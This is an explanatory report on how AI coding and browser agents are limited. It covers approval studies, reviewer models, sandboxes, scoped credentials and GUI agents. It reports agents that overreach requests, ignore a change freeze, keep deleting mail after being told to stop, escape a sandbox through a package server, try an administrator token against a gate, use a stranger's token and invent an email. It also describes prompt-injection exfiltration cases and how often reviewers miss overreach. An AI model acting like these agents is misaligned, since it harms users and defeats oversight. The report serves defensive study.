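Yan's participants were more careful. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. The session was short, and each prompt described the action in everyday words, including any recipient or amount. These conditions may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result.

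People sometimes approve overreach even after reading carefully, because some of it looks helpful. When every action required approval, 88.2% of participants let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and about a third let it read private messages. In another group, a model selected which actions to refer to the user. It referred all seven overreaching actions, and participants approved them 46.1% of the time.

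The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the overreach, the least of any group. When an "ask" rule produced a prompt, participants approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed each action individually. People may have relaxed because they had already set rules. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because participants who chose "never" saw no prompts for those actions, and Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment.

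### A second model as approver

If people approve too readily, another model can review the agent's actions for them. In the system described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without this review. Most other actions, including shell commands, go through a quick filter that errs toward blocking. If the filter flags an action, the reviewing model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides. The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or tool outputs, which might contain planted instructions.

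When reviewing actions, the quick filter alone missed 6.6% of 52 real overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding the second step raised misses to 17% but cut false blocks to 0.4%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two steps together could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

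In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it could take a request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite a branch's history. Sometimes it treated approval of an earlier, similar action as approval of the new one.

After a block, the agent is told the reason and instructed to find a safer way without trying to bypass the restriction. The user is brought in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Letting the agent try again makes false blocks tolerable, but it also usually gives an overreaching agent more than one attempt.

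Independent tests have produced much higher error rates. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests auto mode on AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 operations tasks in which the user's goal is clear but the limits are deliberately vague. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions. One reason was that it doesn't review edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the actions it did review, it let through 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the tasks and don't consider the two results contradictory.

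OpenAI's equivalent, auto-review, judges only requests to act outside Codex's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. In four cases the agent then found a safer alternative, and in the other three it stopped to ask the user.

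Trębacz and colleagues found that auto-review approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved, and refused 90.3% of invented cases of overreach. Some of the users may have approved things they shouldn't have, so the first figure doesn't exactly measure how often auto-review blocks legitimate requests. Auto-review also did well in OpenAI's preliminary test on the Hugging Face runs, but those were attacks on other systems, and much ordinary overreach looks more innocent.

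In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran AmPermBench on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba.

| Reviewer and test | Out-of-scope or dangerous actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real work at Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
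| Auto mode, Anthropic's study with paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Auto mode, AmPermBench (Ji and colleagues), reviewed actions only | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Auto mode, AmPermBench (Yang and colleagues) | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Codex auto-review, AmPermBench (Yang and colleagues) | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Qwen Code, AmPermBench (Yang and colleagues) | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |
| Codex auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues | 9.7% of invented cases | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

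On AmPermBench, the reviewers barely distinguished out-of-scope actions from legitimate ones. Codex's reviewer blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the legitimate ones. Each reviewer judged the actions of its own agent, so the rows for different products aren't a ranking.

Using a stronger model as the reviewer didn't solve the problem. Misses didn't fall for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, they fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict, which Claude Code treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

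The reviewers mostly lacked the information they needed. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that put the action out of scope appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so a careful human colleague would have had to ask.

### Can written instructions be a boundary?

Stating the access rule in the request helps a great deal. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating the agent's limits, for example that it could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to the login component. When the reviewers judged the same actions again, their miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks fell to 2% or 3%. The agents also stayed within scope in all 384 reruns. The added sentences came from the benchmark's answers, so they were complete and correct. Instructions that people write in a hurry would probably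 help less.

Even a complete instruction is only one factor in a model's decision. In one of the Codex tests, the reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk but still approved 16 of them, nearly always noting that the action was reversible or small.

An agent may also ignore an instruction, as Replit's did with Lemkin's freeze on changes. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

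*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares a written rules file with a gate that blocks forbidden requests, using several coding agents. With neutral instructions and no gate, agents crossed the boundary in 4 of 60 runs. With a gate, requests were refused in 5 of 90 steps, all from the OpenCode harness. In one of those steps, the gate refused the agent seven times. The agent reported that it had tried several credentials, including an administrator token from a backup file. The gate refused the operation whichever credential the agent presented, whereas a written rule would have depended on the agent's own judgement.

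A reviewing model is a more independent check than an instruction to the agent, because the reviewer isn't trying to finish the task. But OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that this kind of review isn't "a deterministic security guarantee" and should complement a good sandbox. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Enforced limits can't express everything a user means. A token can restrict an agent to one repository, but it doesn't identify which old branches the team still wants. Written instructions and a reviewer can guide the choice of which branches to keep, and the token limits the damage if they fail. Some written limits can become enforced ones. For example, a storage service could check the environment, owner and component in the instruction about Alex's files, if it records them and offers permissions that specific.

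## What does a sandbox prevent, and what does it cost?

A sandbox limits what a command can reach while it runs, so a script that tries to open a key file fails even if the person or model who reviewed it beforehand missed the danger. The same limits break some ordinary development tools, and an agent that is blocked repeatedly may start looking for a way around the limits.

### Files, processes and network

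A file limit sets which folders a command can read and which it can change. To fix the failing test, the agent has to write to the project folder and read the tools and libraries that the tests use. It doesn't need the rest of the developer's home directory, where the stray credentials are.

Restricting which files a command can change matters even when there are no secrets to protect. A command that can edit a terminal's start-up file can add instructions that run with the developer's full access the next time someone opens a terminal. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to such files in the project folder and to Claude Code's own settings because, Anthropic says, a command could otherwise grant itself permissions. The NVIDIA security team that tests AI products considers it mandatory to block writes to configuration files and outside the workspace, and to limit outbound connections.

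A process limit restricts which other programs a command can see, control or send requests to, because a program outside the sandbox can carry out requests from one inside it. Docker commands, for example, pass their requests to a background program with extensive rights over the machine. Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed command contact that program effectively gives the command access to the whole computer. On a Mac, the sandbox also blocks the messages applications use to launch or control each other.

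A network limit determines which addresses a command can contact. A sandboxed command in Claude Code has no direct network connection, so its traffic must go through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each site's name against a list of allowed sites.

### Operating-system rules, containers and virtual machines

The three main ways to enforce these limits differ mostly in how much the agent shares with the rest of the computer. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files and hardware.

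| Method | What separates the agent from the computer | Main weakness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The kernel refuses one command's requests for certain files and connections | The agent shares the kernel, and the harness chooses which commands to restrict | Some tools fail; little delay |
| Container | The agent gets its own view of files and processes | It normally shares the kernel with the host | Somebody has to build and maintain the container |
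| Virtual machine | The agent gets its own kernel on simulated hardware | Anything placed inside the machine remains exposed | A full start-up, and less visibility from outside |

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes all three kinds of sandbox in use. Code that Claude runs for claude.ai users goes into a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code uses operating-system rules, because developers want it to work with the tools on their own machines and can usually judge a command. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can see only the folder its user selects. Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to evaluate shell commands, so it wanted a boundary that doesn't depend on their judgment.

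Anthropic found that the established isolation software held up in all three products and that the failures occurred in parts Anthropic had written itself, such as the proxy that checked network addresses. A company that builds its own sandbox should therefore probably spend more effort testing the connecting parts it writes than choosing between isolation methods. Pillar Security, a security vendor that compared isolation in 14 products, notes that a sandbox protects the computer around it but not what the user has put inside. For example, a production password in the project folder is as exposed in a virtual machine as on the laptop.

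### Why file and network limits need each other

Each limit leaves a gap in the pull-request task. Suppose the file limit hides everything in the developer's home directory except the project folder, and the network limit allows connections only to GitHub.

| Limits in force | Cloud administrator key | Slack token | Colleague's GitHub token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | The agent can't read it | The agent can't read it | The agent can't read it |
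| Network only | The agent can read it but can't contact the cloud provider | The agent can read it but can't contact Slack | The agent can read it and use it |
| Both | Out of reach, and any missed copy is useless | Out of reach, and any missed copy is useless | Out of reach, but any missed copy works |

Missed copies are common because a secret may also sit in an environment variable or the project's history. The network limit makes most of these copies harmless during the session. But the agent could still write the cloud key into a file and push it to GitHub, where anyone who can read the repository can copy the key and use it from another computer.

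Removing either the file limit or the network limit can also undo the other. Without a file limit, a command could change a program that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access. If the network limit is removed instead, a command could send out any secret it can still read under the file limit.

In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among routine steps, asked it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Because the request came from the user, checks that compare an action with the user's wishes could not catch it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outbound traffic would have stopped the transfer. This was manipulation and not overreach, but the same limits would apply to an agent that decided by itself to send the credentials.

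### What Claude Code, Codex and Cursor allow by default

The three products use similar operating-system rules but have different defaults. The table describes local use as the companies documented it between June and November 2026. It is based partly on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and Cursor's *Run Modes*.

| Default | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | On | On for shell commands that can work in it |
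| Reading, with the sandbox on | Almost the whole computer | Users can add rules that deny particular files | Files outside the workspace too, without approval |
| Writing, with the sandbox on | Project folder and a temporary folder | Workspace and temporary folders, but not the `.git` folder | Workspace and temporary folders, apart from some settings files |
| Network, with the sandbox on | No addresses until someone or something approves them | None | A built-in list of development sites, plus the user's own |
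| When the sandbox blocks a command | The agent may request a rerun outside it | The agent may request approval | The agent may request a rerun outside it, which a second model reviews |
| Setting that removes the limits | `sandbox.enabled: false` | `danger-full-access` | Run Everything |

Codex has the strictest network default. It also protects the `.git` folder, which stores a project's history, so even saving the repair as a commit would normally require approval. In OpenAI's *Permissions*, a newer system still in beta, a user can let commands write to a project but block them from reading any `.env` file in it.

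Cursor's default network list is meant to give access to package managers and language tools, but it is much broader than that. It includes `github.com`, so an agent that found the colleague's GitHub token could push with it. It also includes every address under `googleapis.com`, which Google Cloud uses for its management services. If the leftover cloud key were a Google key, Cursor's defaults could let a command read and use it. Since October 2026, users have been able to choose a stricter setting that requires approval for reading outside the workspace. Cursor calls its run modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary."

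Claude Code's sandbox leaves several gaps even when a user turns it on. It covers shell commands but not Claude's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages, which follow separate permission rules. A user who blocks shell commands from reading the SSH folder therefore has to block the file-reading tool as well. On native Windows, or if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless a setting makes it stop instead. A rule that lets a command run without a prompt also lets Claude Code rerun that command outside the sandbox.

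Users can loosen all of these boundaries one setting at a time, and some changes remove more protection than they appear to. In Codex, turning on network access gives commands unrestricted use of it unless the user also turns on a separate filter. In Claude Code, a user can exempt particular commands, such as those beginning with `docker`, or turn off the file limit while keeping the network limit. Companies can lock some of these settings for their staff.

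The code editor Zed, by contrast, sandboxes its agent's terminal and web-fetching tools by default. Without permission, the agent can't write outside the project, write to `.git`, or make network requests.

### A valid credential at an allowed address

A network limit normally checks where a request is going, not whose credential it carries. The developer has to allow GitHub for the pull request. By default, Claude Code's proxy reads the site's name but not the encrypted contents, so it can't distinguish a push made with the agent's own narrow token from one made with the colleague's. A sandbox that allowed Railway's API would also have let the PocketOS agent delete the production volume if the agent could read the token.

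Anthropic learned from an outside report that Cowork could send a user's files to someone else's Anthropic account through an allowed network destination. Cowork's list of allowed destinations included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs in order to work. A file planted in the user's folder contained instructions and a key to the other account, and Claude used the key to upload other files from the folder there. The proxy let the request through because the API was on the list.

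Anthropic now assumes that putting an address on such a list allows everything anyone can do there. To limit this access, it added a proxy inside the virtual machine that inspects requests to Anthropic's API and accepts only those carrying the session's own token. A similar check for GitHub would reject the colleague's token, but the proxy would first have to decrypt the traffic.

Claude Code's cloud sessions keep the user's GitHub token in a proxy outside the virtual machine and give the agent a narrower credential. But Anthropic warns that anything the agent can read can leak from any sandbox with network access, and that any sandbox with a writable project folder leaves the code open to bad changes. Narrow tokens and brokers have to limit what the agent can do at the addresses the sandbox allows.

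### A shared service can become a way out

OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July 2026 through an internal package server that was part of their sandbox's design. OpenAI had provided the server so that the agents' containers wouldn't have to contact public sites. But many agents could reach it, and it was connected to the outside.

On 9 July, an agent gained administrator control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection, even though the machine's own isolation had failed. The agent then got out by exploiting flaws in the package server.

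Separate layers help only if they don't depend on the same component. If two layers each failed independently in 1% of attempts, both would fail in 0.01%. But if both layers allow agents to use the same service, one flaw in that service can open a route past both.

So OpenAI now requires risky or untrusted code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set in the surrounding cluster. Risky workloads may not reach the internet, either directly or through another system. If a task needs web content, the workload can use only a cached copy. Firewalls outside the workloads enforce these rules, and OpenAI has added controls to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

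OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach. It plans to test the boundaries regularly with its own models and is adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. Much of this work was still under way when OpenAI described it, so it is not yet clear how well the new design works. The new design assumes that any single layer may fail, whereas the old one depended heavily on a package server doing only what its operators expected.

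### What sandboxing costs

The best-documented effect of a sandbox on usefulness is that the agent can work longer without interruption, because a harness that relies on the sandbox doesn't need the user to approve every command.

| Who measured it | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code with its sandbox and without it | 84% fewer permission prompts |
| Cursor | Sandboxed and unsandboxed agents | 40% fewer stops |
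| Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI | Codex with a reviewing model and with manual approval | About 200 times fewer stops for a person |

Cursor published its figure in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026). The OpenAI figure from Trębacz and colleagues mostly measures the effect of adding a reviewing model, since Codex uses a sandbox in both cases. In their example from inside OpenAI, 720 actions needed a decision, but with the reviewing model the agent stopped to ask the user only three times. That is a ratio of 240 to 1, close to the reported one.

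Each company measured its own product, and these figures count interruptions, not failed tasks. The evidence on failures comes mainly from manuals and complaints. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide shows how many ordinary tools assume full access:

- Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox.
- Most database programs can't connect even to an allowed address, because they don't send their traffic through the proxy.
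- On Linux, a sandboxed test can't connect directly to a database running elsewhere on the same laptop.
- Jest, a tool for running JavaScript tests, can hang until the user switches off a helper program.

The pull request could fail on a Mac, where pushing to GitHub over SSH doesn't work inside the sandbox even when GitHub is on the allowlist, and GitHub's command-line tool may be unable to verify its connection. Anthropic suggests pushing over HTTPS instead, or running the affected commands outside the sandbox. Running them outside gives them the developer's full access and stored credentials, so the commands that most need a narrow credential may have the fewest limits. In *Cursor Puts itself in more restrictive Sandbox mode*, a Cursor user reports a similar problem, in which the GitHub tool worked once, then failed until the user told the agent to turn the sandbox off.

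Missing packages are easier to plan for. Codex's cloud version first runs a set-up phase, with network access and any secrets needed to install the project's software. It then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts. This works well when the developer can list the packages in advance, but an agent that needs another package midway through a task cannot install it unless someone has allowed access to a package site.

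Stronger isolation takes more work to set up and run. *Agentics*, an essay by a practitioner, argues that people want agents to be autonomous, easy to set up and secure, but can have only two of the three. It says building an isolated service for background agents takes about a month, but that is one person's estimate. Ready-made products have reduced the effort. For example, Docker offers a free tool that runs Claude Code in a small virtual machine.

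Delay is harder to estimate because Anthropic doesn't give times. It describes its operating-system sandbox as fast and says that Cowork's virtual machine needs a full start-up. Reliability mattered more than delay. The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so any fault at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the harness outside and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help diagnose the fault. It also moved locally installed MCP servers outside, partly because updates to the machine kept breaking them. The isolation also prevented companies' security software from monitoring the agent. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

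### Tight limits and loose ones

Some developers doubt that a sandbox is worth the inconvenience. In *Deep dive on sandbox*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, one user argues that an agent can already read and write files without a terminal, and needs one mainly for cloud tools and tests that connect to other systems. For those tasks, the user calls the sandbox "just a useless obstacle". Another participant replies that the sandbox limits what the agent's commands can physically do. Both are right, because commands that connect to other systems are the most useful to a developer and also the most dangerous with the wrong credential.

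Christodorescu and colleagues see a basic conflict in agent security between performance and least privilege, because agents perform better with more access. Tight limits block some legitimate tasks, and agents most often look for other access when a task is blocked. Looser limits block fewer tasks but make any workaround more harmful.

OpenAI's records from May 2026 contain examples of both. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive without internet access. The agent kept trying, attempted to make the package server fetch material from outside, and accidentally left a file on that server. Four days later, another agent that lacked access to a protein database file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes, and the message board grew.

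The next day, an agent that needed the same protein file did have internet access. It searched public sources, failed to find the file, and then used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face token to continue the search. Internet access had not made the task possible, but it had let the agent reach a stranger's credential.

These few cases don't show how often either problem occurs, but they suggest that loosening the network limit is a poor general remedy for blocked tasks. Supplying the missing file or checking beforehand that each task was possible inside its sandbox would have helped more. For the failing test, a developer could run the test command in the sandbox before starting the agent. If the test can't reach its database there, the agent will have the same trouble.

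### Letting the agent ask

Some needs can't be foreseen, so the agent must be able to ask for more access, but it shouldn't approve its own requests. OpenAI, quoted by Claw Times, says that an agent trained to finish tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome."

The access an agent can request matters as much as who decides on the request. In Claude Code, an agent whose command fails can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, which removes both the file and network limits. In auto mode, it can instead list the sites a command needs. A second model reviews the list with the command, and approval opens those sites for that command only. If the test needs one package, listing the site gives access to one package site for a few seconds, while rerunning the command outside the sandbox would also expose the cloud key.

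Agents sometimes ask for more access than they need. In *Agent preemptively uses required_permissions*, a Cursor user describes an agent that asked for full access on its first attempt at a read-only command, although the user had already made the relevant folder readable in the sandbox. In *Clarifying the relationship between sandbox.json and required_permissions*, a user wants a strict mode in which the agent can't ask to exceed the network rules. Claude Code has a setting that stops the agent from rerunning commands outside the sandbox, except those the user has exempted.

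A sandbox boundary that produces constant approval requests is probably in the wrong place. OpenAI advises users to fix the sandbox, for example by making one extra folder writable, rather than training the reviewer to keep approving the same exception. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected network destinations, blocks known unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Some experiments support giving an agent the option to stop. The Anthropic model that could end a broken task without penalty gave up in every replay, and a hesitant model asked more questions in Codex, which provides a tool for asking, than in another harness. Neither test measured whether a sandboxed agent with a request channel uses fewer stray credentials. The channel also works only if somebody is there to answer. When Codex runs with approvals turned off, it does what it can within its limits. If the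 agent can't push the repair during such a run, the harness should let it leave the finished change in the project folder and report that it lacked a working GitHub login, and should accept that as a valid end to the task.

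## Why are agents that work through a screen harder to limit?

A GUI agent working in the developer's browser gets its authority from login cookies, so it can use the logged-in email and cloud accounts without a key, token or password of its own. Narrow tokens therefore do little to limit it.

### A click from the user's session

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, which the browser sends back with every later request. The cookie identifies the account but doesn't show whether a person or a program made the request. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the guide to Codex's tool for operating Mac applications, warns that sites may treat the agent's clicks and form submissions as coming from the user's account. Anthropic says that network traffic from Claude's browser tools also looks to a site like traffic from the user's own device, even when the user is directing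 the task from a phone.

ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, is an exception. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the browser signs each request cryptographically, so a site can confirm that the request came from ChatGPT. In principle, a site could let its users close their accounts but refuse the same request from the agent. However, the site has to check the signatures, and they identify the product without showing what task the user set.

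Task-limited tokens rarely apply to ordinary web pages. A token's scope works because the service's API checks it on each request. Companies designed their web pages for the account's owner, who is allowed to do everything, so the same cookie usually permits reading, paying and deleting.

### Forwarding one message

Suppose the developer asks a GUI agent to find a garage's July invoice in webmail and forward it to the company's accountant. The logged-in session typically allows all of the following.

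| Action | Does the task need it? | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the invoice and open it | Yes | The agent opens the wrong message |
| Forward it to the accountant | Yes | The agent picks the wrong address |
| Read unrelated messages | No, apart from what the search results show | Private information enters the model's context |
| Delete messages | No | The developer loses mail |
| Create a rule that forwards all new mail | No | Mail keeps leaving after the task ends |
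| Open password-reset messages from other services | No | The agent can get into the developer's other accounts |

Access to a mailbox is more dangerous than access to most accounts because an agent can use it to reset passwords for other services. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the guide to a product that OpenAI has since withdrawn, describes a planted comment that directs an agent to fetch a password-reset code from Gmail and send it to a malicious site. An overreaching agent that couldn't log in to some other service could request a reset and read the code itself, without any planted comment.

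An agent can also go wrong using only the actions the task needs. In Anthropic's test with Opus 4.6, the model sometimes invented an email when the one it was supposed to forward didn't exist.

### Giving the agent a separate browser or account

A browser profile is a separate store of cookies, saved passwords and history, so an agent with its own profile starts without the user's logins. Claude's desktop app has a browser with its own profile, and so does the ChatGPT app, as OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains. An agent using a fresh profile to read public web pages couldn't open the developer's email or cloud control panel.

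However, the agent has to be logged in to webmail to forward the invoice, and once the developer signs in there, the agent can access the whole mailbox again. The separate profile still keeps it out of the cloud control panel, but that protection weakens as the developer signs in to more sites in that profile. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* warns that anything the user signs in to remains available to Claude in later sessions on that computer. Clearing a site's cookies after each task would prevent this, but the developer would have to sign in again next time.

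Users can also copy logins from their usual browser in bulk. At launch, Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* said that the import left out banking, email and single sign-on sites (where one login opens many other services) unless the user chose to include them. Anthropic's current help page says that every site starts selected, with the sensitive ones labelled and listed first. This is the opposite of a fail-safe default, because a user who accepts the list without reading it gives Claude the email login.

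A dedicated account can limit what the agent may do within a service. If the company's accounting software offers a view-only role, an administrator can assign it to the agent's account, and the software will block changes whatever the agent clicks. The log will also show the agent's account instead of the developer's. But the service has to offer suitable roles, and many personal services have only one kind of user. A dedicated account also works poorly for the invoice task. The agent's new mailbox would be empty, so the developer would have to forward the invoice to it, and that is almost the whole task. A dedicated account would work better if the task were regular, because a mail rule could copy every garage invoice to the agent's mailbox.

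Running an agent logged out removes its access to the user's accounts. OpenAI's Atlas browser, which the company scheduled to stop working in August 2026, had a logged-out mode. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* says that in this mode the agent didn't use existing cookies and wasn't logged in to any account unless the user specifically approved it.

The cloud browser began with an even stricter rule. According to an early version of OpenAI's guide, it could use only public pages, and a task stopped if the site required a login or payment. This would have ruled out the invoice task, but the agent could still do harm by submitting public forms or using information from a connected email account. OpenAI later gave up this boundary by adding sign-in, which lets the tool do much more, such as reconciling invoices in accounting software.

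### Permitted sites

A list of permitted sites limits where the agent can use its logins. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes a tool that works in the user's own Chrome profile, on signed-in sites such as Gmail and Salesforce. By default, the tool asks before using each new site, which it identifies by host name, such as `example.com`. If the developer allows only the webmail site, Codex should stay out of the cloud control panel. But the inbox, the delete button and the forwarding rules may all be on the webmail host. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* warns that Claude may take unintended actions across a site the user has chosen to always allow.

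Google designed a finer division for Chrome's agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of web origins (roughly, site addresses) for each task. The agent may only read sites on the first list, but may both read and click on sites on the second. A separate check, which never sees untrusted web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task. For a shopping task, the agent could be allowed to read a recipe site without clicking on it, and to both read and click on the supermarket's site.

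Chrome can also hide embedded content from unrelated sites, so the model never receives it, but the first version tracked only the writable list. Even the full design wouldn't let an agent forward emails while blocking it from deleting them, because both require webmail to be writable.

### Passwords the user enters personally

Several products keep passwords from the model. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that the agent pauses at a login page, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user then enters the password in a secure form. The password goes directly to the remote browser, and neither the model nor ChatGPT keeps it. In Chrome, Google Password Manager can fill in a saved password with the user's permission, and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that the password isn't shared with Gemini.

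Hiding the password from the model prevents it from repeating the password in a message or trying it on another site, but doesn't limit what the agent can do after login. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the cloud browser saves cookies that reopen the session later. The agent can therefore use the account without being able to copy the password, much as it could with a credential broker that accepts every request.

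### Confirmation before consequential actions

Requiring confirmation can limit an agent's use of one button without limiting its use of another on the same page, even when the service offers no account with fewer rights. OpenAI designed the cloud browser to ask before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or other commitment. Chrome's agent is meant to pause before purchases, messages and similar actions, then either ask permission or let the user take over. For the invoice, a useful prompt would show the accountant's address and the attached file.

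The harness first has to recognise which actions need approval, and it usually doesn't include reading. An agent could open a hundred private messages without triggering an approval prompt, then ask permission to forward one. The tests of manual approval also found that people approve too readily when they see many prompts.

Google adds a second model that checks each proposed action against the user's stated goal. Parker presents this mainly as a defence against prompt injection, but the check applies equally to overreach. The second model receives only a description of the action, not the web page, so that text planted on the page can't influence it directly. It might therefore block a new forwarding rule but have trouble detecting that the agent had chosen the wrong invoice. Parker doesn't report how often the second model makes mistakes.

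Companies are also leaving fewer steps for people to do themselves. When Chrome's "auto browse" feature launched in January 2026, the user had to press the buy or post button, according to 9to5Google (2026). Google has since connected the feature to Gemini Spark, its agent for running errands. Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords* reports that the aim is to carry tasks further without the user taking over at every step. McNeal (2026) reports in *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that Google extended auto browse to a cheaper subscription in the US and India in December 2026.

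### What current products allow

The companies' own guides describe these arrangements. Users can relax many of them.

| Product | Accounts within reach | When it asks for access | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser | Those the user signs in to there | Before each new website | Confirmation before commitments and hard-to-reverse actions |
| Codex Chrome extension | Those open in the user's Chrome profile | Before each new website | Separate permission for browsing history |
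| Codex computer use | Those open in permitted applications | Before each new application | May ask before sensitive or disruptive actions |
| Claude's built-in browser | Those the user signs in to there or imports | Before each new website | Automatic review of every action |
| Claude in Chrome | Those open in the user's Chrome profile | Depends on the approval mode | A list of prohibited actions, including purchases and permanent deletions |
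| Claude computer use | Those open in permitted applications | Before each new application | Scans for prompt injection; blocks some financial applications by default |
| Chrome auto browse | Those open in Chrome, and saved passwords with permission | Before sensitive sites, such as banks, and before using a saved password | A second model reviews actions; the agent tries to confirm purchases and messages |

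Claude in Chrome has three approval modes. Claude can ask before each action, review actions automatically and block those it judges unsafe, or skip approvals. Anthropic says some actions are prohibited in every mode, but doesn't explain in its guide whether separate software enforces these prohibitions or Claude has only learned to follow them. According to the guide, nothing checks Claude's actions automatically in skip mode.

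Desktop agents are harder to contain than browser agents because they can operate any application the user permits. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* states that computer use has "no sandbox between Claude and your applications." Claude's code runs in a virtual machine, but Anthropic explains that this limits only where the code runs, not what Claude reads or does. Permission for one application can also affect another. If Claude clicks a link in an email program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never allowed Claude to use Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

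Codex's sandbox still applies to shell commands, but OpenAI warns that computer use can change applications and system settings outside the project folder. OpenAI prevents Codex from operating terminal applications or Codex itself, because that could bypass its security rules. Codex also can't log in as an administrator or approve a Mac's security and privacy prompts.

In both Codex tools, the harness holds much broader permissions than it lets the agent use. The Chrome extension may ask for permission to read and change the user's data on all websites. On a Mac, according to heise's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state*, the screen-recording and accessibility permissions let Codex do essentially anything on the computer, and Codex itself asks which applications it may use. If Codex's check failed, the operating system probably wouldn't stop a click in the wrong application.

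### A browser with full system rights

In the OpenAI training task where the page couldn't set a post's time, the browser had more privileges than it needed. The task only required it to display a locally hosted social media site and send the site what the agent entered. OpenAI found that the browser was running with root privileges, which let a program change protected files and interfere with other programs. The agent used those privileges to change the time anyway.

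The browser should have run under an ordinary account with no control over the website's software. The agent then probably couldn't have followed the instruction, and it should have reported that the page couldn't set the time. A list of permitted sites wouldn't have prevented what happened, because the agent was supposed to use that site. Hiding a password or forbidding the agent to log in as an administrator wouldn't have helped either, since the browser already had administrator rights.

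### Replacing the screen with a programming interface

A limited programming interface could give the invoice agent just two operations, one to find an invoice from the garage and one to forward it to the accountant. The agent would have no operation for deleting mail or creating a forwarding rule. The harness could also compare the recipient's address with the approved one without interpreting a screenshot, though the agent could still choose the wrong month's invoice.

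The gain depends on how well the developer divides and describes the operations. Anthropic lets companies require approval for each task in which Claude changes something through a connector, its term for such an interface. Read-only operations are exempt only if the connector labels them as such. Anthropic says most connectors built by customers don't, so users have to approve harmless reading too. If a mail service offers only one permission for the whole mailbox, the company has to build the two-operation interface itself and keep the broader credential away from the agent.

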